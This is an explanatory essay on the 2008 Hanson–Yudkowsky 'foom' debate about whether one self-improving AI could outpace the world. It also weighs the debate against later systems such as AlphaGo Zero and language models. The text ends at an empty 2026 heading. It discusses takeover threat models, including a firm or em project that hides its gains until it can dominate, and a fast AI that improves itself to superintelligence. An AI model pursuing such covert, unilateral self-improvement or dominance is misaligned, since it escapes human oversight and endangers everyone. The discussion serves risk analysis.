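# The Hanson–Yudkowsky Foom Debate: Does Intelligence Have a Simple Core?

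## The 2008 debate and the question it turned on

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky called this "foom", and the exchange became known as the foom debate.

The mathematician I. J. Good had earlier pointed out that a machine smarter than its makers would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter one, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion. Hanson did not deny that something like this might happen, but he doubted that it would happen inside one project. His doubt reflected a disagreement about whether intelligence consists of a few general principles that somebody might discover or a great mass of particular knowledge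 and skill with no shortcut to it.

The answer matters for safety. Hanson thought that if many AIs improved side by side and traded with one another, property rights and other institutions could keep the peace among them and with humans. Yudkowsky thought that if one AI overtook everyone else, its values would determine what happened next, and a single mistake in them could be fatal.

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had spent nine years as a computer researcher. He often applied standard ideas from the study of economic growth to unusual topics. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which focused mainly on the intelligence explosion. He preferred to reason about what goes on inside a mind, and he thought economic history was a poor guide to an unprecedented event.

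MIRI later gathered the posts in a free ebook, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It includes the two men's comments on each other's posts, three guest posts (two by Carl Shulman, one by James Miller) and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. It also has a 56-page summary by Kaj Sotala (Haggstrom 2013) and Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The order is mostly chronological, except for two posts from June 2008 and one of Hanson's from 2010.

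The live debate took place on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion. The audience began at 45 to 40 in his favour and ended at 33 to 32 against, with many more people undecided. Hanson considered this a win but gave it little weight, because contrarians usually gain votes at such events.

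### Common ground, and ems

On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. He also wrote that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2013), who sided with Hanson against a sudden foom, was surprised that Hanson considered superintelligence plausible at all.

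Neither man claimed to know the date. Yudkowsky also would not put numbers on growth. He said he could infer from his theory that things should speed up, but the theory was too weak to give a doubling time.

Hanson thought his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. The guess was cautious, since within two weeks Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local jump was "likely".

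Hanson expected whole brain emulations, or ems, to come first. An em is a scanned human brain run as software, and he thought trends pointed to working ems in about two to six decades. In his scenario, dozens of groups would join the race once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and the leader would be perhaps a year ahead. Most later savings would come from many small improvements, secrets would leak, and the whole economy would shift to a faster growth rate without a single owner dominating it.

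Shulman's guest posts attacked this on its own ground. Once an em engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the leading project can put ems to work on making better ems. Let *s* be the researcher-years spent so far on em design, *h* the project's stock of hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h · e(s)

because hardware times efficiency gives the size of the workforce, and the workforce adds to *s*. Steady doubling needs *e* to rise with *s* in one particular way. If *e* rises much more slowly, progress crawls. A project that gets hold of ten times the hardware, say because its government hands over the national server farms, gets an explosion.

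Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that an owner who uses an em in-house gives up the rent it could have earned, so that rent is its true cost, and that anyone else with money can pay for research too. This is right once ems are on the market. But Shulman's project keeps its design secret and sells only what the ems produce, so for a time nobody else has any ems to hire. Miller added that he expected the American and Chinese militaries to race, each taking large risks with safety for fear that the other would win.

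### Foom, recursion, architecture and content

Yudkowsky set out his central claim on 1 December, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, as against years or decades. "Foom" meant far smarter than anything else around, and able to produce quickly the kind of technology that would take people decades. Ten days later he loosened the timing and wrote that a foom lasting two years would still carry his argument. (Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it.)

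Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". In a local takeoff, one AI project pulls far ahead of all others, while in a global takeoff a whole economy of AIs speeds up together. Hanson was willing to believe in a fast takeoff because earlier jumps in growth suggested to him that the world economy might one day double every week to month.

Recursive self-improvement drives Yudkowsky's scenario. He used the term for an AI rewriting the algorithms it thinks with. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a better way of storing and retrieving memories than algorithm X. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses X for its own memory. If it finds a better algorithm, it can install it in itself and begin the next task with a better mind. Yudkowsky refused to apply the term to people inventing farming or science, because those inventions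 left the human brain as it was.

Hanson introduced the other pair of terms, architecture and content, in *Wrapping Up* on 7 December. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features. Its content is its many small modular features, including learned facts, routines, strategies and built-in expectations about what to attend to. He used the distinction to explain why he doubted a local takeoff. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share content under common standards, the AI industry as a whole may grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could pull far ahead of the others.

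The line between architecture and content is less clear than the definitions suggest. Yudkowsky counted knowing to look for causes in one's surroundings as architecture, although it is also a kind of knowledge. At Jane Street, Hanson agreed that a head like Yudkowsky's could hold far more than it does, but said he would call most of the additions content where Yudkowsky might call them architecture. Some of the dispute that follows is about which label to use.

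### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the debate with a business plan on 12 November, before any of these definitions appeared. Tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, the whole set can improve in a burst, though such bursts usually end quickly. Hanson thought that at most three in history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

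Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that asks a venture capitalist for money. It has picked out a promising set of tools that aid one another, and it plans to spend millions to push them through such a burst. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will stay hidden until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, and so "take over the world". The possible winnings are so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the reader that the firm had that chance.

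He then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, best known as the inventor of the computer mouse. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. He saw early that computers were unusually good at helping people make better computer tools, and he foresaw those tools in some detail. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. No group was a better candidate for UberTool's head start. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

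Hanson concluded that Engelbart had not missed some key insight, and that a trip forward in time to see modern software would not have helped him much. He argued that most tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He said that anyone who finds UberTool far-fetched should therefore explain why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would do better.

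Yudkowsky wrote that his first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He gave a fuller answer on 26 November in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He agreed that Engelbart's project could not have taken over anything. He argued that its loop of improvement left out the brain processes that do most of the work of thinking, which people cannot observe in themselves and no software of the time could change.

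Yudkowsky illustrated the point with made-up figures. Suppose Engelbart expects cut-and-paste to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is 2%, because the writer still has to do the hard part, which is thinking of good sentences and good arguments. A gain of that sort also does little to produce the next one. To describe this, Yudkowsky borrowed the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor gives rise to. The reaction dies away when *k* is 0.9994 and grows without any further push when *k* is 1.0006. If each improvement of size *g* brings another of size *kg*, and *k* is below 1, the total gain is only g/(1 − k). With *k* at one tenth, a 2% gain ends up as about 2.2%.

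Engelbart's team also depended on other people for its chips, its electricity and most of the advances it used, which weakened the loop further. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% improvement in its own productivity increases its speed by only 0.5%. It cannot outpace a world with a thousand times as many brains, so it may as well join that world and sell its product. Yudkowsky wrote that this would change if UberTool "was itself a mind" and could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders do.

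This is a good explanation of Engelbart's failure, though Yudkowsky admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. Engelbart's loop ran through unaltered human brains, so his failure is weak evidence about a loop that doesn't. But Hanson is still right that an AI working without the rest of the world must supply for itself everything the world would otherwise provide. If that consists of thousands of small insights, the AI has to find them all quickly. Whether it could depends on how much a few large insights could achieve.

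### Four claims in one question

By 7 December both men had arrived at that point separately. Hanson wrote that the dispute came down to how powerful architecture is in AI, and how many architectural insights people could find, and how quickly. Yudkowsky spent his walk that day asking himself "How much of the AI problem compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. He tired himself out and did not publish an answer. In the post that described the walk, he went on to complain that Hanson's models treat minds as closed boxes, much like people but cheaper. When Hanson quoted passages from the post as the answer, Yudkowsky replied that the passages had nothing to do with the question, which was simply what he had been working on that day.

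It is still the best short statement of what divided them, but it holds several claims that later writers often run together:

1. A compact core exists, that is, a small set of general principles from which most of what we call intelligence would follow.
2. People can find that core and understand it.
3. Finding it brings very large gains in ability.
4. The gains stay with the finder.

Hanson told Yudkowsky that some systems are a mass of details, and that the record of finding powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. In reply, Yudkowsky insisted on separating whether compact insights exist from how likely anyone was to find them in reasonable time. Either objection could hold without the other. People might even build an AI without ever finding the core. Yudkowsky accepted that copying a brain part by part, or rerunning evolution on an enormous computer, would eventually work without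 anybody understanding the result.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how large the gains would have to be. Twenty insights that each double a system's power multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought this nowhere near enough. He estimated that going from insignificance to world domination would take more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Yudkowsky pictured some years of human work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. A million is six orders of magnitude, so by Yudkowsky's figures Hanson's twenty insights would take the AI from the critical point to advanced nanotechnology. However, the two may not have been measuring the same thing, since Hanson had in mind something like economic output.

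Who keeps the gains is also a separate question. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between saying that no great leap in ability was possible and saying that many teams would make it together. He asked to treat "Does that potential exist?" and "Is that potential centralized?" as separate questions. If the discoverer of a compact theory of intelligence published it, every laboratory could use it at once, which might produce a very fast global takeoff with no single winner. Shulman's runaway em project, by contrast, needs no theory of intelligence, only a working copy of a brain and more computers than anyone else can use.

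## The arguments for a compact core and for accumulated content, 2008–2013

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a compact core was the human brain. It is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and its prefrontal cortex is about six times as large as expected. By his figure, we share 95% of our DNA with chimpanzees. Evolution had only about five million years to turn a chimpanzee-like ape into a human. A fairly small change in the brain therefore seems to have made an enormous difference to the animal's abilities.

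He was fairly sure from this that better brains did not become harder to find on the way up to human level, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He wrote that the evidence only "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold, a point at which a few last changes turn a passable design into an extraordinary one, because five million years is long enough for many separate adaptations to add up.

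Hanson's explanation was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for it. He thought culture brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of it, and then it accumulates. In that case, humans succeeded mostly through accumulated content, and the change in the brain only had to be large enough to start this process. Hanson added that the rest of us would still outcompete a group of people who had a better brain architecture but were left alone in a forest.

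At Jane Street, Yudkowsky asked why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson replied that people have domesticated very few species and that most animals refuse to take orders. This is a weak answer, since disobedience is hardly the main reason chimpanzees can't do physics. But the argument from culture doesn't depend on it. An ape's brain would have to change before it could learn language, but a human brain without culture would not do physics either. The comparison with chimpanzees also doesn't show how many more steps of this kind lie above us, which is what Hanson kept asking.

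### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find new ideas, and it could rewrite those heuristics, including the ones it used for rewriting. It made some useful changes to itself, which led to a few more, and then it stopped improving.

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search. Lenat thought it had too little knowledge. He concluded that researchers overrated architecture and that programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. He thought people would have to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a program could read and ask questions for itself, and his next project, Cyc, was meant to do this. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck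 in AI and wrote that they changed Cyc's code only when new content required it.

On 1 December 2008 Hanson defended the Cyc project in a post titled *I Heart Cyc*. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He thought that without the brain's hidden algorithms, a store of typed-in facts was only "a tape recorder playing back human words".

Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. But Cyc's database, which had recorded that Paris is the capital of France, would now record that G17 stands in relation G402 to G9, and nothing in the machine would connect these symbols with a city or a country. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic.

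Hanson answered that a person would fail the same test. If somebody swapped every word you spoke or heard for a random one, you could no longer hold a conversation. This is a good objection to the test, but it doesn't answer most of Yudkowsky's complaint. A person with scrambled words could still recognise Paris and walk around it, because human knowledge is also tied to sight and movement, whereas Cyc had only the words. Yudkowsky added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't, and that nobody knew which weak ability would be the best to build on.

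By 2011 Cyc had a great deal of content and still did not learn fast. Yudkowsky counted this against Lenat's theory. Hanson said it had never been clear how much knowledge would be enough, which makes the theory hard to refute. He also acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or the wrong format. That seems right, and it makes Cyc a poor test of the general claim, because its failure is much stronger evidence against hand-typed logical sentences than against content gathered in some other way.

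### Alchemists and cities

Yudkowsky thought intelligence looked like a mass of tricks because AI researchers did not yet understand it, and that they were mistaking their own ignorance for a fact about minds. On 7 December he compared them to alchemists, who memorised endless things one could do with acid. The alchemists found their work difficult but did not suspect that they were missing a whole science. Much of it became easier after chemists discovered atoms and molecules.

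Yudkowsky therefore rejected plans for building an AI that nobody understands, such as running neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain or waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet. When an acquaintance asked whether he used neural networks, he said "emphatically not". The acquaintance thought it wonderful that such networks solve problems without anybody knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that a builder who doesn't know how an AI works can't predict that it will do any good.

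That is an argument about safety, and it would hold even if the networks worked very well. He also argued that people who hope to succeed without understanding usually fail, but he did not think they must. Four days earlier he had described programmers with only partial insight who build a mind duller than their own but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, works out the theory of intelligence on its own, and then goes foom. He called this the main nightmare scenario. So a compact core could matter a great deal even if no human ever finds it.

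Chemistry is also a less clear example than he suggested. Atomic theory is compact, but finding a new drug or catalyst still takes years of trial and error.

Hanson preferred to compare minds with cities. In a February 2010 post, he cited an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006. Most of that value comes from how the city is organised, which nobody understands at a deep level. Hanson wrote that nobody fears that some brilliant people will discover a mathematical theory of cities, design a far better city, use the profits to improve the theory, and eventually take over the world. This is because a city works by "getting lots of details right", and its parts depend on one another so closely that nobody knows enough to redesign it all at once. He thought the same was true of minds.

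Yudkowsky answered at Jane Street that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. Both men chose comparisons that assume their own conclusions. Hanson's comparison to a city has a further flaw. A new city in the desert would fail mainly for lack of people, however good its design. Knowledge is the mind's equivalent of those people, and a machine can copy knowledge much more easily than a mayor can attract residents.

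### How many insights

Hanson meant his twenty insights to show how much a core would have to achieve. He estimated that an AI would have to increase its power by twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world, counting the world's population as about ten orders of magnitude and assuming that the AI would start well below a single human. Twenty orders of magnitude is more than sixty doublings, and to fit even sixty into a week, the AI would have to double its power every 2.8 hours.

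In 2011, after reviewing what cognitive science did and did not understand, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights were needed, each about as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He said the number was "definitely not one" and not a thousand. If ten insights had to supply all twenty of Hanson's orders of magnitude, each would have to multiply the AI's power by a hundred. Each would need a factor of only about four to supply the six orders that Yudkowsky thought might separate a self-improving AI from advanced nanotechnology. He did not expect all of the gain to come from insights, since an AI could also run on faster chips and take over more of them.

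Yudkowsky thought the brain's visible flaws showed how much room there was for improvement. In his view, scientists spend so little of their thinking on key insights, and so much on red herrings and silly ideas, that fixing this alone would bring at least a thousandfold speedup. Hanson replied that finding a flaw is different from knowing how to build the whole system, just as someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

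Hanson's evidence came from the history of innovation. Locomotives, for instance, became faster and more efficient through many small improvements. He also drew on his time in AI research, where older colleagues saw most new architectures as old ones under new names. This is better evidence than an intuition about the number ten, but it mostly concerns gradual improvements to existing inventions, while Yudkowsky's claim was about the initial invention.

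### Recursion

Yudkowsky also argued from the speed of past progress. Natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant force, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains then stayed about the same while people used them to build knowledge, and knowledge and technology grew roughly exponentially. People did not use that knowledge to redesign the brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms would be using its knowledge to improve its own intelligence.

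He expressed this as a change of equation. If *y* is progress and *t* is time, then

y = f(t)

becomes

dy/dt = f(y)

so that the speed of progress depends on how much progress there has already been. His illustration was a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays 10% a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $300 after thirty years and still holds the bond, which makes $400. An owner who reinvests the interest at the same rate has about $1,745.

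A stronger example started from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he took to happen every eighteen months. Let computer speed be e^t. Now suppose the chip designers are themselves software running on the latest chips, so that progress depends on the time they experience, *y*, and no longer on the calendar. Then

dy/dt = e^y, and so y = −ln(C − t)

which becomes infinite at the finite time *C*. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the whole endless series fits into three years. Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity or in the scenario. He wanted to show how a strong loop differs from a weak one. Real chip designers use computers too, but he guessed that giving Intel's engineers machines from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time only to about seventeen months.

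A loop can also run out of improvements to make. A compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, may speed itself up by 50% once and gain nothing more after that. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall, as Eurisko did, or improve explosively. Steady growth at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. But he did not think anyone could describe a real AI by solving such equations.

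The equations also allow outcomes between a fizzle and an explosion. Let f(y) = y^a. If *a* is above 1, growth becomes infinite in finite time, and if *a* equals 1, it is exponential. But if *a* is one half, progress grows as the square of time. Yudkowsky therefore needs the further premise that such middling growth would still look very fast or very slow to us. In support, he noted that a 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, which he considered a narrow range for a takeoff to fall in.

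Hanson objected that real growth has dozens of causes, many of which speed each other up in loops. Together they usually produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of these causes and leaves out the rest, including diminishing returns, can get a curve that runs to infinity. A foom would require a loop much stronger than everything that slows it down. Yudkowsky answered that all this growth took place with the same human brain. He was right that this makes the historical record a weaker guide, but it gives no reason to think that an AI's self-improvement loop would be strong enough.

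### Sharing, and what a baby starts with

Even a strong loop would produce a local takeoff only if the gains stayed with one project. Yudkowsky thought they would, because AIs of different designs have trouble exchanging what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concepts about it, they in effect think in different languages. He pointed out that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it. Programmers shared raw data and let each program do its own learning, and he thought this would get easier as computing became cheaper. He expected that AIs clever enough to trade improvements in their code would already understand AI theory, and that the foom would have started by then.

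Hanson replied on 6 December that most technologies begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few standards. After that, he argued, people who start from scratch rarely beat a large group that shares its improvements. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

Yudkowsky asked whether that wasn't roughly how a human baby learns. The exchange that followed was the closest he and Hanson came to agreement in the debate. Hanson said that a baby has raw data and a good architecture, but also a lot of inherited information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and parents who direct its attention. Yudkowsky wrote that this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that the AI would start with substantially less built in. It would mostly need priors, the expectations a mind has before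 it sees the evidence.

Hanson agreed that well-chosen priors were the key, and said he counted them as content. They still disagreed about how much an AI must inherit. Hanson thought good priors would not take it very far without "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind could learn what it needed from a few programmers and, later, from a large supply of electronic data.

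### The 2011 debate

The two men returned to this point at Jane Street. Hanson doubted that a machine could be smart in general without knowing a lot about particular things, and said that a box in a basement would begin far behind the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that it could download much of what it lacked from the internet. He argued that Hanson needed to show not only that minds need content, but also that there is "no master trick" for acquiring it. He said that learning was one such trick and science was another, since chemists and biologists rely on the same experimental method.

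Hanson replied four days later in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people had probably tried something like science many times before, but in communities too small for it to work, and that science required no change in the brain. On IQ, Yudkowsky had cited the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others, which suggests a common cause. Hanson thought this correlation might exist because clever people marry one another, or because some brains have more of a chemical resource that every task uses.

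Yudkowsky had also pointed to mistakes people reliably make, such as failing the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a simple rule. Hanson answered that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that these errors may do little harm in ordinary life. These replies show that one can explain the facts without large undiscovered insights, but they do not rule such insights out. To argue that there are none, Hanson relied on the record of innovation.

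Hanson also argued that for a local foom to happen, there would have to be many powerful insights still to find, and an AI built on one of them would have to find the next faster than all other teams combined. Fast chips and editable code would not give one team an advantage, he argued, because every team would have them. He considered the whole scenario quite unlikely.

During the debate, Hanson described one way a single project might leap ahead. A brain emulation does nothing useful until it is correct, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when a project first got emulation right, it could suddenly run a great many copies. He thought this order of events relatively unlikely.

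### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed the question in terms that depend less on labels like architecture and content. He asked how much additional thinking an AI gets back if it uses its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and again used *k*, the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, to describe three possible outcomes.

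If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For example, if an amount of work *w* improves the AI only by log(*w*), a million units of work give an improvement of about 13.8. Reinvesting that gain raises the total improvement to log(1,000,013.8), only about 0.00001 more. If *k* is slightly above 1, AIs speed up the world economy, but no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the result is an explosion.

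The added condition that returns come quickly was important. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without the delay, the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories would grow much more slowly than one that can rewrite its software or rent more machines, even if each round of investment brought equal returns.

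Yudkowsky did not claim to know *k*. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which past observations would rule it out, and he wanted to derive the curves from underlying causes rather than from resemblances to earlier events. Hanson had defended the opposite approach in February 2013. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth. But dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, so he wanted a specific reason to expect this one to cause a fourth jump. He thought the concepts for analyzing growth should come from economics until AIs showed substantial growth of their own.

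The value of *k* would not show whether intelligence has a compact core. A large *k* might come mostly from the returns to buying more hardware, and *k* might be small because the core is simple and already close to as efficient as it can get.

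## What later AI systems showed about the two views, 2017–2026

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from records of expert human games. They used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and looked ahead by playing games out to the end with partly random moves. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned without human games or hand-made features. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and was stronger than every earlier version.

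Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he pointed out that the program improved when its makers threw away all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He had understood Hanson to say that such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. He added that, on Hanson's view, adapting AI to a new domain should take components from many companies, so a single laboratory shouldn't be able to pull far ahead with such a simple design. Go programs had also gone in two years from being no threat to professionals to being too strong for them to beat, without self-improvement. Yudkowsky had not foreseen this either. He had lost money betting against AlphaGo, and wrote that reality took "a more extreme position than I did".

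Hanson replied that the debate had been about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple tools that beat people at a narrow job, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most real problems, he argued, need complicated combinations of such tools, and he doubted that finding another one was much evidence about whether some last tool would let its owner foom.

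Go is a special case. Both players see the whole board, the rules are exact, and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs, which isn't possible for a task like running a restaurant. Saying that AlphaGo Zero did without content is also slightly misleading, because Hanson's definition of content includes learned knowledge, and the network had learned a great deal after three days. It did without human content because an AI can easily generate its own in Go.

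Hanson also wrote in his reply that the best evidence on whether broad ability needs complexity is how complex broadly able systems are. The human brain was arguably the only example in 2017, and he expected artificial systems to add to the evidence. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson said he would change his mind if AI systems kept gaining ability over the long run without becoming more complex.

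### The 2023 scorecard

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss Yudkowsky's ideas, searched the ebook of the debate for predictions that could be checked against later events. Using a single document made it harder to cherry-pick. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whether the outcome would have been more surprising to someone who held Hanson's view or Yudkowsky's.

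Yudkowsky won on Cyc, the hand-entered database of common sense that Hanson had defended. The best AI systems did not use it and outperformed it at nearly everything. Yudkowsky also won on ems, which looked as distant in 2023 as in 2008, while AI had advanced. The reviewer counted this as only a small point in his favor because both men had given very wide ranges of dates.

Hanson was right that AI systems could readily share advances. Yudkowsky had expected AIs of different designs to have trouble exchanging either knowledge or improved algorithms. The field settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. Developers reuse what a network has learned on one task for another, and they can adapt a language model to handle images. They can also average the weights (the learned numbers) of two image generators that started from the same model. Improvements to the transformer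 help speech recognition, image recognition and language modelling.

The reviewer gave the most weight to computing power. Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered far more than hardware. In a 2008 comment, he roughly estimated that a desktop computer of that year, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", could run a mind about as smart as a human's. He thought a superintelligence could probably design such a mind to run on something substantially smaller. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

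Much of the evidence from the following decade favored Hanson. People usually date the rise of deep learning from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. Its makers used graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in machine learning runs doubled about every six months. None of this refutes the desktop estimate, because the right program might still exist. Yudkowsky later attributed the heavy use of computing to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". That may be true, but with that explanation, no amount of progress through larger computers could count against his view.

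The reviewer thought two other topics were too unclear to score. The first was how much an AI needs human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero favoured Yudkowsky, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II had to start by learning from human play, and language models train on much of what people have written. The report on Google's language model PaLM 2 lists more people for work on the data than on the architecture. The second topic was whether a few insights would be enough. Rockets rest on a few principles but are still complicated machines, so "few insights" and "simple design" are different predictions, and the debate had not distinguished them.

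The reviewer judged Hanson slightly ahead overall, but allowed that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight might call it a draw. The reviewer also preferred Hanson's method, because his ideas from economics had predicted better than Yudkowsky's inferences from evolution and skull size.

Many commenters disagreed. One argued that if Hanson's view were right, deep learning should not have worked at all. Hanson had praised Cyc because he expected that people would have to build intelligence skill by skill, but a single general method then learned the skills by itself. This is the most serious objection to the scorecard. Hanson was right about sharing and hardware, but those points concern how the industry developed, and he backed the wrong approach to how machines acquire knowledge.

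Others disputed the verdict on sharing. Developers mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one. If two models have learned different facts, nobody can easily combine them into one that knows both. Averaging weights works well only when the networks share their early training. In reply, some pointed to research on joining separately trained networks, and to hobbyists who were training open models on the answers of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky therefore had a point about AIs that think in different languages, but his conclusion that gains would stay with the AI that made them doesn't follow if a rival can learn from its answers.

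A commenter thought that if somebody had sent the main deep learning papers back to 2008, researchers would have got quite far on the hardware they had. Another noted that training takes much more computing power than running a finished model, which a laptop can do. The reviewer answered that the models that fit on a laptop were much less able than the best ones and couldn't keep learning, and that a 2023 laptop is more powerful than a 2008 desktop.

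### Why language models fit neither picture

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. After each wrong guess, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. The procedure is short and includes nothing specific to chemistry, law or French, yet the trained weights hold a great deal of information about all three.

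A model like GPT-4 looks like a compact core if judged by the length of its program, but like Hanson's mass of content if judged by how much the program has absorbed. Hanson's 2017 test has no clear result because he did not say whether complexity that a system learns should count the same as complexity that engineers put in. A commenter on the scorecard argued that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in the computing power that went into it. Such a change would be close to the growth in ability without growth in complexity that the earlier commenter had asked for. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the same step as a hundred little improvements.

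Yudkowsky later said that deep learning had generalised further, and with simpler designs, than he had argued. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that reality had turned out to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He remembered telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no special cortex for designing cars, and design cars anyway. The 2023 reviewer searched the ebook for this argument and could not find it. In the nearest passage, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to replace a human in biology research could also learn many other jobs, but he did not address whether its design would be simple.

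Yudkowsky's admission is also rather flattering to his theory. Simple designs did generalise, but only after training on a vast amount of human writing with enormous computing power. In 2008 he had expected a good design to need much less of both. Hanson was right that an AI would need large parts of what humanity already knows, but wrong to dismiss as fantasy the idea that feeding data into the right architecture could get anywhere near human-level intelligence. He could answer that text is hardly raw data, since people have already decided what is worth writing down.

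Hanson has kept his general outlook. According to a 2023 recap of his position, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the world economy will enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continue. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now.

### Generality, speed and locality in 2026

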